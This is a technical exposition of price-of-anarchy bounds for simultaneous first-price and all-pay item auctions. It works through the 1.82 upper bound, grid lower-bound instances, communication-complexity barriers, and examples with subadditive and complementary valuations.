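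The proof works if every bidder draws her bids on different items independently. The problem may also be harmless when rivals concentrate on a few items at a time. A low rival bid on item j then tends to come with high bids elsewhere, so a submodular bidder who wins j tends to win less of everything else, which makes j worth more to her. The multiplication then understates welfare, which doesn't invalidate an upper bound on the price of anarchy. It isn't obvious how to repair the proof when a rival bids either high on everything or low on everything, although the theorem may well be true. The first inequality doesn't need this independence, so the bound of 2 is unaffected.

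### Combining the two inequalities

The first inequality gives a weak bound when bids are low, and the second when bids are high. If the highest bid is uniform between 0 and o_j, the first guarantees 1/2 of the item's share and the second guarantees 2/3. If the highest bid is always close to o_j, the first guarantees nearly all of the share and the second almost none of it.

Both inequalities hold for the sum over all items, so we can't simply pick the better one for each item. Instead, Christodoulou and colleagues add λ times the second inequality to the first and divide by 1 + λ:

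SW ≥ (1/(1 + λ)) · Σ_j ( A_j + ∫ (1 − F_j(x) + λ√F_j(x)) dx ).

What is the smallest value that an item's term in this sum can take? Measure money in units of o_j, so that o_j = 1, and write u = x + A_j. All we know about F_j(x) is that it lies between 0 and u. The expression 1 − F + λ√F is concave in F, so over this range it is smallest at one of the two ends. At F = 0 it equals 1, and at F = u it equals 1 − u + λ√u. The second value is smaller exactly when u exceeds λ². In the worst case, therefore,

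F_j(x) = 0 if x + A_j < λ², and F_j(x) = x + A_j otherwise.

The distribution is zero at first and then follows the upper limit, which is a straight line. Integrating gives

λ² + ∫ (1 − u + λ√u) du = (3 + 4λ − λ⁴)/6,

where u runs from λ² to 1. This calculation assumes that A_j is at most λ², and a larger A_j only increases the total.

Christodoulou and colleagues find the same distribution by shifting probability between bid levels. At this point they define A from F_j, the distribution of the highest bid, although in the two inequalities A_j comes from the rivals' bids alone. The difference does not affect the result, because the calculation uses only F_j(x) ≤ (x + A_j)/o_j, which holds for the original A_j.

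Equilibrium welfare is therefore at least

(3 + 4λ − λ⁴)/(6 + 6λ)

times the optimal welfare, for every λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is 1/2, the old guarantee. It is largest near λ = 0.56, where it equals 5.142/9.36 ≈ 0.549. The price of anarchy is at most the reciprocal, about 1.82.

The table below shows how the two inequalities balance. Each row assumes a distribution function that is zero until x + A_j reaches a cut-off t and then equals x + A_j. The entries are fractions of o_j.

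| Cut-off t | First inequality | Second inequality | Weighted average with λ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.560 |
| 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.646 | 0.555 |
| 0.2 | 0.520 | 0.607 | 0.551 |
| 0.314 | 0.549 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.431 | 0.555 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.641 |

The best weight λ makes the two guarantees equal in the worst row. An adversary would choose lower bids if λ were smaller and higher bids if it were larger.

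The structural facts about equilibrium bids don't improve the bound on their own. The worst distribution usually has a gap below the cut-off and then a jump, and these facts rule out both. But if A_j is exactly 0.314, there is no gap and the jump is at a bid of 0, where the facts allow it. The item's term in the sum is still the same in this case.

### The gap between 1.58 and 1.82

The lower bound of e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 comes from an instance with many items and submodular bidders. The upper bound of 1.82 is therefore not known to be tight, and several steps in its proof use loose estimates.

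The largest avoidable loss seems to be in the step that bounds the bidders' contributions in terms of √F_j. With two bidders per item, the contribution is at least 2√F_j. The same calculation then gives a bound of about 1.45, again assuming that rivals' bids on different items are independent. So under that assumption, an instance that loses a factor of 1.58 must have at least three bidders competing for some items.

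With many bidders, the contribution can be smaller. Suppose one bidder has G_i = F_j at some bid level x, and each of the others has a G close to 1. With suitable densities, the contribution at x is then 2√F_j − F_j. When F_j is 1/4, this is 0.75, compared with the 0.5 that the proof uses. If no other combination of bidders gives a smaller contribution, replacing √F_j with 2√F_j − F_j would lower the bound from 1.82 to about 1.73. The new bound would probably still not be tight, because this combination cannot occur at every bid level. The other bidders must make some positive bids to keep the first bidder's winning probability rising, and then their G's are not all close to 1 at lower levels.

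The first inequality also leaves out the losing bids, which make up a third of the revenue when two bidders both value an item at 1. The losing bids cannot all be zero, since at least two bidders use every bid level, but improving the bound would require a lower limit on their size that holds in every equilibrium.

A third loss comes from adding up marginal values. Suppose a bidder wins three items and values any one of them at 2, any two at 3 and all three at 4. Removing any one item lowers her value by 1, so the second inequality counts 1 for each item, or 3 in total, instead of 4. If a bidder needs only one item and wins two, the total is 0. The loss is small if bidders rarely win items they don't need.

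It is hard to say where in the interval the true value lies. First-price and all-pay auctions have the same price of anarchy with subadditive bidders, so they might also share the value 1.58 with XOS bidders. But for a single item, the price of anarchy is 1 in the first-price auction and 1.185 in the all-pay auction, because losers' payments cause an additional efficiency loss. An instance that combined this loss with the one from item bidding could have a price of anarchy above 1.58, but nobody seems to have found one.

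No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have narrowed the gap. Recent work on all-pay auctions has mostly focused on budgets. *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2025) constructs equilibria for two bidders with limited budgets and up to three items, and shows that an equilibrium may not exist. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* leaves open the question for mixed equilibria without budgets.

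## Instances that prove lower bounds

A lower bound on the price of anarchy needs only one bad example, or a sequence of examples whose ratios approach the bound. The figure of 1.58 for simultaneous all-pay auctions comes from such a sequence. Each example has four parts:

- the bidders' valuations
- a distribution of bids for every bidder
- a proof that no bidder gains by bidding differently
- the expected welfare, and an allocation that does better

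The better allocation need not be optimal, because any allocation gives a lower bound on OPT. The third part is usually the hardest, because a bidder can change her bids on all m items at once, including items she normally ignores, and the proof must show that no such change is profitable.

### An example from 1979

The oldest example predates the concept of the price of anarchy by twenty years. In *An Example of a Multi-Object Auction Game* (1979), Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Weber tried to explain why companies' bids for offshore oil leases varied so much. They argued that the variation came partly from uncertainty about the leases and partly from the auction method.

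In an example that Roughgarden and colleagues retell, n bidders compete for n items. Each bidder values any item at 1, gains nothing from a second one, and may bid on only one item. The winner of an item pays her bid.

With two bidders, Alice and Bob, there is an equilibrium in which each picks an item by tossing a coin and then bids at most x with probability x/(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1/2. Suppose Alice bids x. Half the time Bob has picked the other item and she wins. Otherwise she wins if he bids less than x. Her chance of winning is therefore

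1/2 + (1/2) · x/(1 − x) = 1/(2(1 − x)).

If she wins with a bid of x, she earns 1 − x, so every bid up to 1/2 gives her an expected utility of 1/2, and higher bids give her less. The bidders in this example know all the values, yet their bids range from 0 to half the value of an item.

Half the time Alice and Bob pick the same item, and the other item stays unsold. Expected welfare is therefore 3/2 instead of 2, a ratio of 4/3. With n bidders and n items, the probability that nobody picks a given item is (1 − 1/n)^n, which tends to 1/e, so the ratio tends to 1/(1 − 1/e) = e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

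The example depends on the rule that each bidder may bid on only one item. If Alice could bid on both, she would bid a cent on each. Bob bids on only one of them, so she would be sure to win the other and earn almost 1 instead of 1/2. A lower bound for item bidding, where bidders may bid on everything, needs an example in which no bidder gains from this deviation.

### Four items in a square

*Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* gives such an example. Its smallest version has four items, arranged in two rows and two columns. Alice's value for a set of items is the number of rows in which she has at least one item, so a second item from the same row is worth nothing extra to her. Bob's value is the number of columns in which he has at least one item.

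If Alice gets the top left and bottom right items and Bob gets the other two, each has a value of 2, and welfare is 4, the maximum possible.

In equilibrium, Alice picks one of the two columns at random and bids x on each of its items, which gives her a bid in each row. Bob picks a row at random and bids y on each of its items. They draw x and y independently from the distribution of the 1979 example. If Alice picks the left column and Bob the top row, the bids are as follows.

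| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | Alice bids x, Bob bids y | Bob bids y |
| Bottom row | Alice bids x | No bid |

A third bidder, the *dummy*, values everything at 0, bids 0 on every item, and receives the items that get no positive bid.

Alice can consider each row separately, because her value is a sum over rows. Within a row, a single bid of x wins with probability 1/(2(1 − x)), as before, and earns her 1/2 in expectation. A second bid in the same row never gets her an item when the first bid alone would not, and she sometimes has to pay for it. If Bob has picked this row, he bids y on both items, so Alice's lower bid can win only when her higher bid wins too. If he has picked the other row, she wins with either bid. Bidding a cent on everything doesn't help, since she would lose both items in Bob's row. The same reasoning applies to Bob and his columns, so the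 bids are in equilibrium.

Whichever column and row they pick, three items go to someone who wants them and one goes to the dummy. Welfare is always 3, and the ratio is 4/3.

The unsold item, at the bottom right of the table, is of no use to anyone by the end of the auction, because Alice already has an item in the bottom row and Bob already has one in the right column. To reach a welfare of 4, the bidders would have to exchange items they have already won. They lose a quarter of the optimal welfare because they fail to coordinate, although an optimal allocation is easy to find.

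### More bidders and more dimensions

With n real bidders, the square becomes an n-dimensional grid of n^n items. Each item has n coordinates between 1 and n, and bidder i is assigned the i-th coordinate. Each set of n items that differ only in that coordinate is one of her *lines*. Her value for a set of items is the number of her lines that contain at least one of them. With three bidders, the 27 items form a cube, and each bidder has nine lines of three items.

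In equilibrium, every bidder picks a value of her own coordinate at random and makes the same bid on all the items that have it. In the cube these items form a layer of nine, one from each of her lines. Write c for ((n − 1)/n)^(n−1), which is 1/2 for two bidders and approaches 1/e. Her bid is at most x with probability

G(x) = (n − 1) · ( (1 − x)^(−1/(n−1)) − 1 ),

for x between 0 and 1 − c. A given rival bids on a given item with probability 1/n, so a bid of x beats all n − 1 rivals with probability

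( (n − 1)/n + G(x)/n )^(n−1) = c/(1 − x).

A win earns 1 − x, so the bidder expects to earn c on each line with any bid up to 1 − c. Bidding more only raises the price she pays. A second bid on the same line is again useless, because each rival either bids the same amount on the whole line or bids nothing on it.

The optimal allocation assigns each item to a bidder according to the sum of the item's coordinates modulo n. Moving one step along a line changes the sum by 1, so the n items on a line go to n different bidders. Every bidder therefore gets exactly one item on each of her lines, and every item adds to welfare. Optimal welfare is n^n, and equilibrium welfare is lower by 1 for every item without a bid.

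| Real bidders | Items | Share of items without a bid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25.0% | 1.333 |
| 3 | 27 | 29.6% | 1.421 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 32.8% | 1.487 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 34.9% | 1.535 |
| Limit | | 36.8% | 1.582 |

The grid proves much less for auctions with few items. Even a ratio of 1.5 requires six bidders and 46,656 items.

The valuations are OXS, meaning that each bidder has separate needs and each item can meet at most one of them. OXS valuations are a strict subset of submodular valuations, so the lower bound of 1.58 also holds for submodular and XOS bidders.

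### Why these prices are the worst

The construction starts from the price distribution for which the smoothness bound for first-price auctions is tight. If the item is worth 1 to a bidder, the price she faces, which is the highest rival bid, is at most x with probability 1/(e(1 − x)), and every bid up to 1 − 1/e earns her 1/e in expectation. Putting more weight on low prices would let one of her bids earn more than 1/e, and putting more weight on high prices would increase the seller's revenue, so either change would raise the lower bound on welfare.

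A second requirement for an equilibrium to attain the bound is that the bidder who gets the item in the optimal allocation hardly ever raises its price herself, because only her rivals' bids count as revenue in the proof.

In a single-item first-price auction, no equilibrium can meet both conditions, because every mixed equilibrium is efficient. The grid meets both in the limit. The winning probability c/(1 − x) approaches 1/(e(1 − x)), and each bidder bids on any particular item with probability only 1/n. The rivals who set the price would also gain 1 from the item, so they aren't bidding out of spite.

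### The all-pay version

The same paper adapts the grid to any auction in which the highest bidder wins and each bidder's payment depends only on her own bid and on whether she wins. The items, the valuations and the random choice of layers stay the same, up to a rescaling of the values that the all-pay rule doesn't need. Only the sizes of the bids change. Under the all-pay rule, a bidder's bid is at most x with probability

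G(x) = n(c + x)^(1/(n−1)) − (n − 1),

again for x between 0 and 1 − c. A bid of x then wins with probability c + x. The bidder pays x whether she wins or not, so she earns c + x − x = c on each line, exactly as in the first-price version.

For two bidders, this distribution is uniform between 0 and 1/2. When Alice bids x on an item, she wins with probability 1/2 + x and earns 1/2 in expectation. A second bid in the same row is even less attractive, because she pays it whether or not she wins.

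An item stays unsold when it lies outside every bidder's layer, regardless of the size of the bids. The share of unsold items is therefore the same under the first-price and all-pay rules, and the ratio tends to e/(e − 1) in both cases. The seller's revenue is also the same. With two bidders, welfare is 3 and each bidder earns 1 under either rule, which leaves 1 for the seller. The average bid is 0.31 in the first-price version and 0.25 in the all-pay version, where Alice and Bob together pay for four bids instead of three.

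A single-item all-pay auction is inefficient because the item can go to a bidder who values it less than another bidder does. The inefficiency of the all-pay grid does not come from this loss, since everyone who makes a positive bid on an item would gain exactly 1 from winning it.

The proof of the upper bound is also not tight on the grid. In the limit, the bidders' total utility is 0.368 per item and the seller collects 0.264, of which about 0.064 comes from losing bids. The first inequality in the proof of the 1.82 bound counts only the highest bid on each item, so it guarantees welfare of only 0.568 per item, while the actual welfare is 0.632. A worse equilibrium would need smaller losing bids or lower utilities.

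Every bidder in the grid correlates her bids across items, the case that the proof of the 1.82 bound does not handle properly. The correlation causes no problem here because each item she bids on adds 1 to her value, whatever else she wins.

The construction also works for intermediate payment rules, even if the rules differ between items. Each bidder then draws one random number and sets all her bids at that quantile of their respective distributions. No such rule can therefore have a price of anarchy below 1.58 for XOS bidders. The paper's upper bound depends on θ, the largest share of a winner's payment that a loser can owe for the same bid. It is 1.58 for θ = 0, 1.74 for θ = 1/2 and 2 for θ = 1, the all-pay case. The first-price auction, which has θ = 0, therefore has the lowest possible price of anarchy in this family.

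### Limits on every simple auction

*Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2014) proves lower bounds for auctions outside this family without constructing a bad equilibrium for each format. It shows that if an auction had simple bids and only good equilibria, the bidders would have a way to estimate the maximum welfare with little communication. Earlier work had proved that this is impossible for some classes of valuations, so no such auction exists for those classes.

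Each bidder knows only her own valuation, which may consist of 2^m separate numbers. The bidders exchange messages to find out whether a good allocation exists, and we count only the bits they send, not the computation they do. An adviser who knows all the valuations may also make an announcement at the start, but the bidders must be able to check it.

Suppose n subadditive bidders know that the optimal welfare is either 2n or at most n + 1 (for 100 bidders, either 200 or at most 101). Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira proved that if the number of items grows somewhat faster than n², the number of bits the bidders need to tell the two cases apart grows exponentially in the number of items. This is true even if all the bidders' values are 1 or 2.

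Now suppose that some simple auction had a price of anarchy of 1.9 for these bidders. They could then proceed as follows:

1. The adviser announces an approximate equilibrium of the auction, meaning bid distributions from which no bidder can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating.
2. Each bidder checks privately that she can't gain more than ε. She needs only her own valuation and the announced distributions for this.
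3. Each bidder reports her expected value in the equilibrium, and they add up the reports.
4. If optimal welfare is 200, the total is at least 200/1.9, or about 105. Otherwise it is at most 101.

The bidders would then have distinguished the two cases. Doing so with only a few bits would contradict the result of Dobzinski and colleagues, so no simple auction can have a price of anarchy of 1.9. The same argument applies to every number below 2.

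The announcement has to be short, which isn't obvious, because an equilibrium may randomise over an enormous number of bids. Roughgarden uses a theorem by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta. They draw a sample of bids for each bidder from an exact equilibrium and show that, with positive probability, choosing uniformly from these samples is an approximate equilibrium. With n bidders who each have N possible bids, and with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, a sample of

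12n² · ln(n²N)/ε²

bids per bidder is enough. The sample size depends only on the logarithm of N. Under item bidding with whole-number bids, this logarithm is proportional to the number of items, so doubling the number of items roughly doubles the sample. A full description of a valuation grows from 2^m numbers to 2^(2m).

An auction is "simple" here if the number of possible bids grows more slowly than doubly exponentially in m, which in effect means that a bid is too short to describe a whole valuation. Some condition of this kind is necessary because, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) points out, an auction in which bidders report their entire valuations can have equilibria with optimal welfare.

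### The limits for each class of valuations

The following table compares the limits for all simple auctions with the known bounds for the two item-bidding formats.

| Valuations | Lower bound for every simple auction | First-price item bidding | All-pay item bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular | 2e/(2e − 1) ≈ 1.23 | 1.58 | 1.58 to 1.82 |
| XOS | e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 to 1.82 |
| Subadditive | 2 | 2 | 2 |

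With arbitrary valuations, including complements, the lower bound is the smaller of n and roughly √m, so no simple auction can guarantee a fixed share of the optimal welfare. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) concludes that any auction with good guarantees for such bidders must be complex.

The method also transfers easily to other settings. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) applies it to resources that can be split into arbitrary shares. The paper proves that finding good allocations requires too much communication, which implies a lower bound of 2 for every simple mechanism with subadditive users, without the need to construct a new equilibrium.

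The results in the first column of numbers hold for approximate equilibria, so an auction could in principle do better in all its exact equilibria. Roughgarden gives three reasons not to expect much from this possibility. First, the known techniques for proving upper bounds apply almost equally well to approximate equilibria, so they cannot prove guarantees better than these limits. Second, in many games, a small change to the payoffs turns an approximate equilibrium into an exact one. Third, we could learn little about real behaviour from a guarantee that failed as soon as bidders made tiny mistakes.

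He knew of no class of games in which exact and approximate equilibria have clearly different prices of anarchy. Single-item all-pay auctions without tied values are a small example, with a price of anarchy of 8/7 for exact equilibria and at least 1.185 for approximate ones.

The method does not apply to pure equilibria because they may not exist. In first-price item auctions, any pure equilibrium is efficient, even though finding an efficient allocation can require exponential communication. Both can be true because the hard cases have no pure equilibrium for the adviser to announce.

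Based on the table, a seller who faces XOS bidders and cares about the worst case has little reason to use anything other than first-price item bidding. No other simple format can guarantee more than 63% of the optimal welfare, at least if bidders may be slightly off equilibrium. The organiser of an all-pay contest with many prizes has a known guarantee of 55%, or 50% if the gap in the proof of the 1.82 bound can't be closed. Changing the format could raise that guarantee to at most 63%. With subadditive bidders, the two formats have the same worst case.

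The best possible guarantee for submodular bidders is still unknown. Feige and Vondrák showed that such bidders can secure slightly more than 63% of the optimal welfare with little communication, so the communication method cannot prove a limit of 1.58 for them. The method gives no limit for the OXS valuations of the grid, because Nisan and Segal showed that bidders with those valuations can find an optimal allocation with little communication. The grid rules out a better guarantee only for auctions in which the highest bidder wins each item and payments depend on a bidder's own bid. Roughgarden asked whether some other simple auction has a price of anarchy below 1.58 for submodular bidders, and Roughgarden and colleagues still listed the best possible guarantee as an open problem two years later.

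## Subadditive valuations and valuations with complements

When bidders are subadditive, first-price and all-pay item bidding both guarantee at least half of the optimal welfare, and no simple auction can guarantee more. The proof has each bidder imitate her rivals, because the composition theorem requires a property that subadditive valuations may lack. If items are complements, neither format guarantees any fixed share of the optimal welfare, and the possible loss grows with the number of items.

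### Values without additive support

The missing property is an *additive support*, which assigns a number to each item in a bidder's optimal share. The numbers sum to the value of the whole share, and the numbers for any part of it sum to at most the value of that part.

With two items, if a valuation is subadditive, the value of the pair can always be split so that neither item gets more than it is worth alone, because the pair is worth at most the sum of the two single values. With three items, there may be no split that gives every set of items at most its value. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (Feldman, Fu and colleagues, 2012) uses a valuation of this kind, in which any one or two of three items are worth 10 and all three are worth 20. Any two items can then get at most 10 in total. Adding up the three pairs counts every item twice, so the three items together get at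 most 15, which is 5 short of the full value.

The shortfall can be much larger. Suppose a shop outside the auction sells the items only in overlapping packages for 10 each, and a bidder values a set of items at the least she would have to pay the shop to get it. This valuation is subadditive, because packages that cover one set and packages that cover another together cover both. If the packages are the three possible pairs of three items, then one, two and three items are again worth 10, 10 and 20. For larger examples, label both the items and the packages with the nonzero binary strings of length k, and let a package contain an item if the number of positions where both strings have a one is odd. It then takes k packages to cover all the items, although each package contains more than half of them.

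| Items | Items per package | Value of all items | Most the numbers can add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 7 | 4 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 15 | 8 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 1,023 | 512 | 100 | 19.98 |

The value of the full set grows with the logarithm of the number of items, but the sum of the numbers stays below 20. Feldman and colleagues note that the gap is never more than logarithmic. A proof that replaces subadditive valuations with the nearest XOS ones therefore loses a logarithmic factor, which is how Hassidim and colleagues got a bound of order log m for first-price auctions.

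Using XOS valuations as an approximation can still be worthwhile if the gap is small. With the earlier values of 2, 3 and 5, the numbers add up to 90% of the full value. If every bidder's valuation can be approximated at least this well, the smoothness method bounds the price of anarchy in first-price auctions by 1.58/0.9, or about 1.76. For all-pay auctions, the same calculation gives 2/0.9, or about 2.22, which is worse than the bound of 2 that holds for all subadditive bidders.

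### Copying the rivals' bids

Without an additive support, a bidder has no obvious way to divide her value among separate bids. Feldman and colleagues have her copy her rivals' bids instead. If the auction took place every day and her rivals kept their mixed strategies unchanged, she could pick an earlier day at random, look up the highest rival bid on each item that day, and bid those amounts today.

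Suppose the highest rival bids on a bidder's three items are equally likely to be (1, 5, 2) or (3, 2, 4), and she picks one of the same two lists at random for her own bids. If she bids the first list and her rivals bid the second, she wins only the second item. If she bids the second and they bid the first, she wins the other two items. Suppose the second item is worth 10 to her, the first and third are together worth 10, and all three are worth 20. Then these two equally likely cases give her an average value of 10, half the value of all three items. When both sides use the same list, a tiny increase in her bids wins her all three.

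*Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* also contains the general proof, which is hardly longer. Let O_i be bidder i's share of the optimal allocation, and let p be the random list of the highest rival bids on the items in O_i. Bidder i draws a list b from the distribution of p, independently of her rivals' actual bids. She bids b on O_i and 0 on everything else. Let W(b, p) be the set of items in O_i where b is at least as high as p.

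1. The lists b and p are independent and have the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing on average: E[v_i(W(b, p))] = E[v_i(W(p, b))].
2. Every item in O_i belongs to W(b, p), to W(p, b) or to both. By subadditivity, the values of these two sets add up to at least v_i(O_i).
3. The expected value of what she wins is therefore at least v_i(O_i)/2.
4. She pays at most the sum of her bids, which on average equals the sum of the highest rival bids.

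Her expected utility from this deviation is at least

½ · v_i(O_i) − Σ_{j∈O_i} E[p_j].

To win ties, she adds a small amount ε to every bid, which reduces the factor ½ by as little as she likes. The rival bid p_j is at most the revenue from item j under either payment rule. Adding up the inequalities for all bidders therefore gives

Σ_i E[u_i] ≥ ½ · OPT − E[R].

These are the constants (1/2, 1) that the smoothness method gives for XOS bidders in all-pay auctions, so equilibrium welfare is again at least half the optimum.

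The bidder has to draw her bids on all the items at once, because the first step swaps complete lists of bids. If her rivals tend to bid high on two items together, she must also tend to bid high on both together.

This deviation depends on the distribution of the rivals' bids, whereas a smoothness deviation must work against every possible list of bids. Feldman and colleagues write that subadditive valuations do not seem to allow a smoothness deviation. The distribution is fixed in equilibrium, so the bidder may use it to choose her deviation as long as she doesn't see the bids themselves. The argument therefore also covers coarse correlated equilibria.

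*Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* also covers many other payment rules, in which a bidder's payment depends on her bid and its rank. For example, only the two highest bidders on each item might pay. The bound of 2 still holds if higher bids cost more and a winner never pays less than a loser with the same bid.

### Two bidders who lose half of the welfare

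The same paper shows that mixed equilibria can come arbitrarily close to losing half of the optimal welfare, even with only two bidders. There are m items. Alice values the full set at 2 and any smaller non-empty set at 1. Bob needs only one item, which is worth 1/√m to him. Under the all-pay rule, the following bids are in equilibrium if ties go to Alice:

- Bob picks one item at random and draws his bid on it uniformly from [0, 1/m].
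- Alice makes the same bid on every item. It is 0 with probability 1 − 1/√m, and otherwise she draws it uniformly from [0, 1/m].

Alice always wins the m − 1 items that Bob ignores, which are together worth 1 to her. If she bids y on every item, she also wins the contested one with probability my. Completing the set is worth another 1, so her expected value rises by my, but she also pays my in total. Her expected utility is therefore 1 whatever y is. Bidding more on some items than on others doesn't help, because she doesn't know which one Bob has picked.

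If Bob bids x, he wins with probability 1 − 1/√m + x√m. His expected value is 1/√m − 1/m + x, so after paying x he is left with 1/√m − 1/m for every bid in the range. Bidding on a second item would gain him nothing, because Alice bids the same on all items and his lower bid could win only when his higher bid did too.

The optimal allocation gives everything to Alice, for a welfare of 2. In equilibrium she completes the set with probability only 1/(2√m), and otherwise Bob takes an item worth very little to him. Expected welfare is 1 + 3/(2√m) − 1/(2m), which approaches 1 as the number of items grows.

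Bob competes for a single item, but Alice has to win all m. To be sure of completing the set, she would have to bid 1/m on each item. Her bids would total 1, exactly what the last item is worth to her.

Under the first-price rule, Bob bids at most x with probability (m − 1)x/(1 − x), and Alice bids at most y with probability (v − 1/m)/(v − y), where v = 1/√m is Bob's value. The ratios are nearly the same.

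| Items | Ratio, all-pay | Ratio, first-price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 1.38 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 1.74 |
| 10,000 | 1.97 | 1.97 |

So the two payment rules have the same price of anarchy here, although they differ for additive bidders (1 for first-price and 1.185 for all-pay auctions) and perhaps for XOS bidders. Bidders don't pay their losing bids under the first-price rule, but this saves Alice almost nothing in this example, because she wins at least m − 1 of the m items she bids on. The proof of the upper bound doesn't use this saving either, because it already assumes that the bidder who copies her rivals pays all her bids.

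The instance also shows why no better deviation could improve the bound. Alice is already bidding as well as she can, but for large m she earns 1, half the value of her optimal share, and the seller collects almost nothing. The inequality for bid-copying therefore holds almost with equality for her.

### A bidder who wins only half of what she needs

Subadditivity limits the loss because, however we split a bundle in two, one part is worth at least half of the whole. With complements, both parts may be worthless, so a bidder who copies her rivals may gain nothing from whichever part she wins.

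In the earlier example, Alice is an AND bidder who values a pair of items at 10, and Bob is an OR bidder who values either one at 8. In one equilibrium under the all-pay rule, Bob picks an item at random and bids an amount drawn uniformly from [0, 5]. Alice bids equal amounts on the two items, both 0 with probability 3/8 and otherwise drawn uniformly from [0, 5]. Ties again go to Alice.

If Alice bids 2 on each item, she outbids Bob 40% of the time, so she gets an average value of 4 from the pair and pays 4. The other 60% of the time, she still pays 4 but gets only one item, which she can't use. All her other bids also break even on average. Bob wins with probability 3/8 + x/8 when he bids x, so he earns 3 on average whatever he bids.

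Overall, Alice gets the pair only 31% of the time. Expected welfare is 8.625 instead of 10, a ratio of 1.16. If Bob's value is just above 5, the ratio rises to about 1.33.

The ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare grows without bound as the number of items increases. This happens in the earlier m-item instance if Alice instead values the full set at 1 and every smaller set at 0. She wins at least m − 1 items whatever she bids, so the change always lowers her utility by exactly 1 and the old bids are still in equilibrium. The optimum falls from 2 to 1, and equilibrium welfare falls from slightly more than 1 to almost 0. Under the all-pay rule, the ratio is roughly two thirds of √m, or 6.9 for 100 items and 67 for 10,000.

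### How fast the loss grows

Hassidim and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy of first-price item bidding with arbitrary valuations is at least of order √m and at most of order m. Their examples include *single-minded* bidders, who each want one particular bundle and get no value from anything less.

In a simple example of this kind, the items form a k-by-k grid, with one bidder for each row and one for each column. Each bidder values her complete row or column at 1. The best allocation gives every row bidder her row, or every column bidder her column, for a welfare of k.

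Suppose every bidder draws one amount and bids it on all the items in her line. Under the all-pay rule, she bids at most x with probability (kx)^(1/k), for x between 0 and 1/k. A row bidder who bids x faces a different column bidder on each item, so she outbids all k of them with probability kx. She also pays kx in total, so she earns nothing on average. She can't do better with unequal bids. If her chances of winning the items are g_1, …, g_k, she wins the whole row with probability g_1 · … · g_k and pays the average of g_1^k, …, g_k^k, which is at least as large as that product by the AM-GM inequality. In the first-price version, only the exponent changes, to 1/(k − 1).

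A bidder completes her line only if she bids more than all k bidders who cross it, which happens with probability 1/(k + 1). There are 2k bidders, so expected welfare is 2k/(k + 1), which is below 2 for any grid size. The ratio of optimal to expected welfare is therefore (k + 1)/2, or 5.5 for 100 items.

The first-price auction also has an efficient pure equilibrium on the grid, in which everyone bids 1/k on each item in her line and ties go to the rows. An auction with a good equilibrium can therefore also have a very bad one. In other examples, Hassidim and colleagues show that even the best mixed equilibrium has welfare below the optimum by a factor of order √(m/log m).

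That the loss is at most of order m follows from another deviation that uses the distribution of rival bids. Let s be the number of items in bidder i's optimal share. On each of them, she bids 2s times the average highest rival bid. A non-negative random amount exceeds 2s times its average with probability at most 1/(2s), so she wins all s items at least half the time. Her utility is therefore at least

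½ · v_i(O_i) − 2s · Σ_{j∈O_i} E[p_j],

even if she pays all her bids. (If the average on some item is 0, she bids a tiny amount there.) Since s is at most m, the constants are (1/2, 2m), and the price of anarchy is at most 4m under both payment rules. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* uses bids of this type for second-price auctions.

This argument gives a better bound when the bundles are small. If no bidder gets more than s items in the optimal allocation, the price of anarchy is at most 4s, however many items are for sale. The grid, where s = k, has a ratio of (s + 1)/2, so 4s is within a factor of 8 of the best possible bound. When bidders want pairs of items, for example, the auction loses at most seven eighths of the optimal welfare.

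### Letting bidders name their bundles

If single-minded bidders could bid on their whole bundle, they would avoid winning only a useless part of it. This removes the exposure problem, but the auction then needs a rule for choosing among overlapping bundles. The obvious rule, accepting the compatible bids with the highest total, can reduce welfare to 1/m of the optimum. In the earlier example, two large bidders each bid 1 for all ten items and shut out ten small bidders, who each value one item at 1. The small bidders could win together by bidding 0.11 each, but none of them gains by raising her bid alone.

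Hartline reviews a greedy rule that does better. It ranks bids by the amount divided by the square root of the number of items, and accepts each bid in that order if all its items are still available. The bad equilibrium disappears because a large bid of 1 for ten items now scores 0.32, so a small bidder who bids 0.33 wins her item on her own and earns 0.67.

The guarantee follows from two properties of the greedy rule. First, the accepted bids total at least 1/√m of the highest possible total. Suppose the rule accepts a bid b for s items. It may block bids b_1, b_2, … from the best combination, for s_1, s_2, … items. There are at most s of these, since their bundles are disjoint and each overlaps the accepted one. They all rank lower, so

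Σ b_k ≤ (b/√s) · Σ √s_k ≤ (b/√s) · √(s · m) = b√m.

Second, the same bidders still win if all the losers raise their bids to just below what each would need to win. Hartline calls this property coalitional non-bossiness. The rule that maximises the total of the accepted bids lacks it, as in the example where the small bidders all bid 0.11.

The two properties imply a competitive efficiency of at least 1/√m, which means that revenue is at least 1/√m times the sum of the bids that bidders have to beat over the best compatible combination. If winners pay their bids, multiplying this by the individual efficiency of 1 − 1/e shows that every equilibrium achieves at least (1 − 1/e)/√m of the optimal welfare. For 100 items, this guarantees 6.3% of the optimal welfare, while the general bound of 4m for item bidding guarantees only 0.25%.

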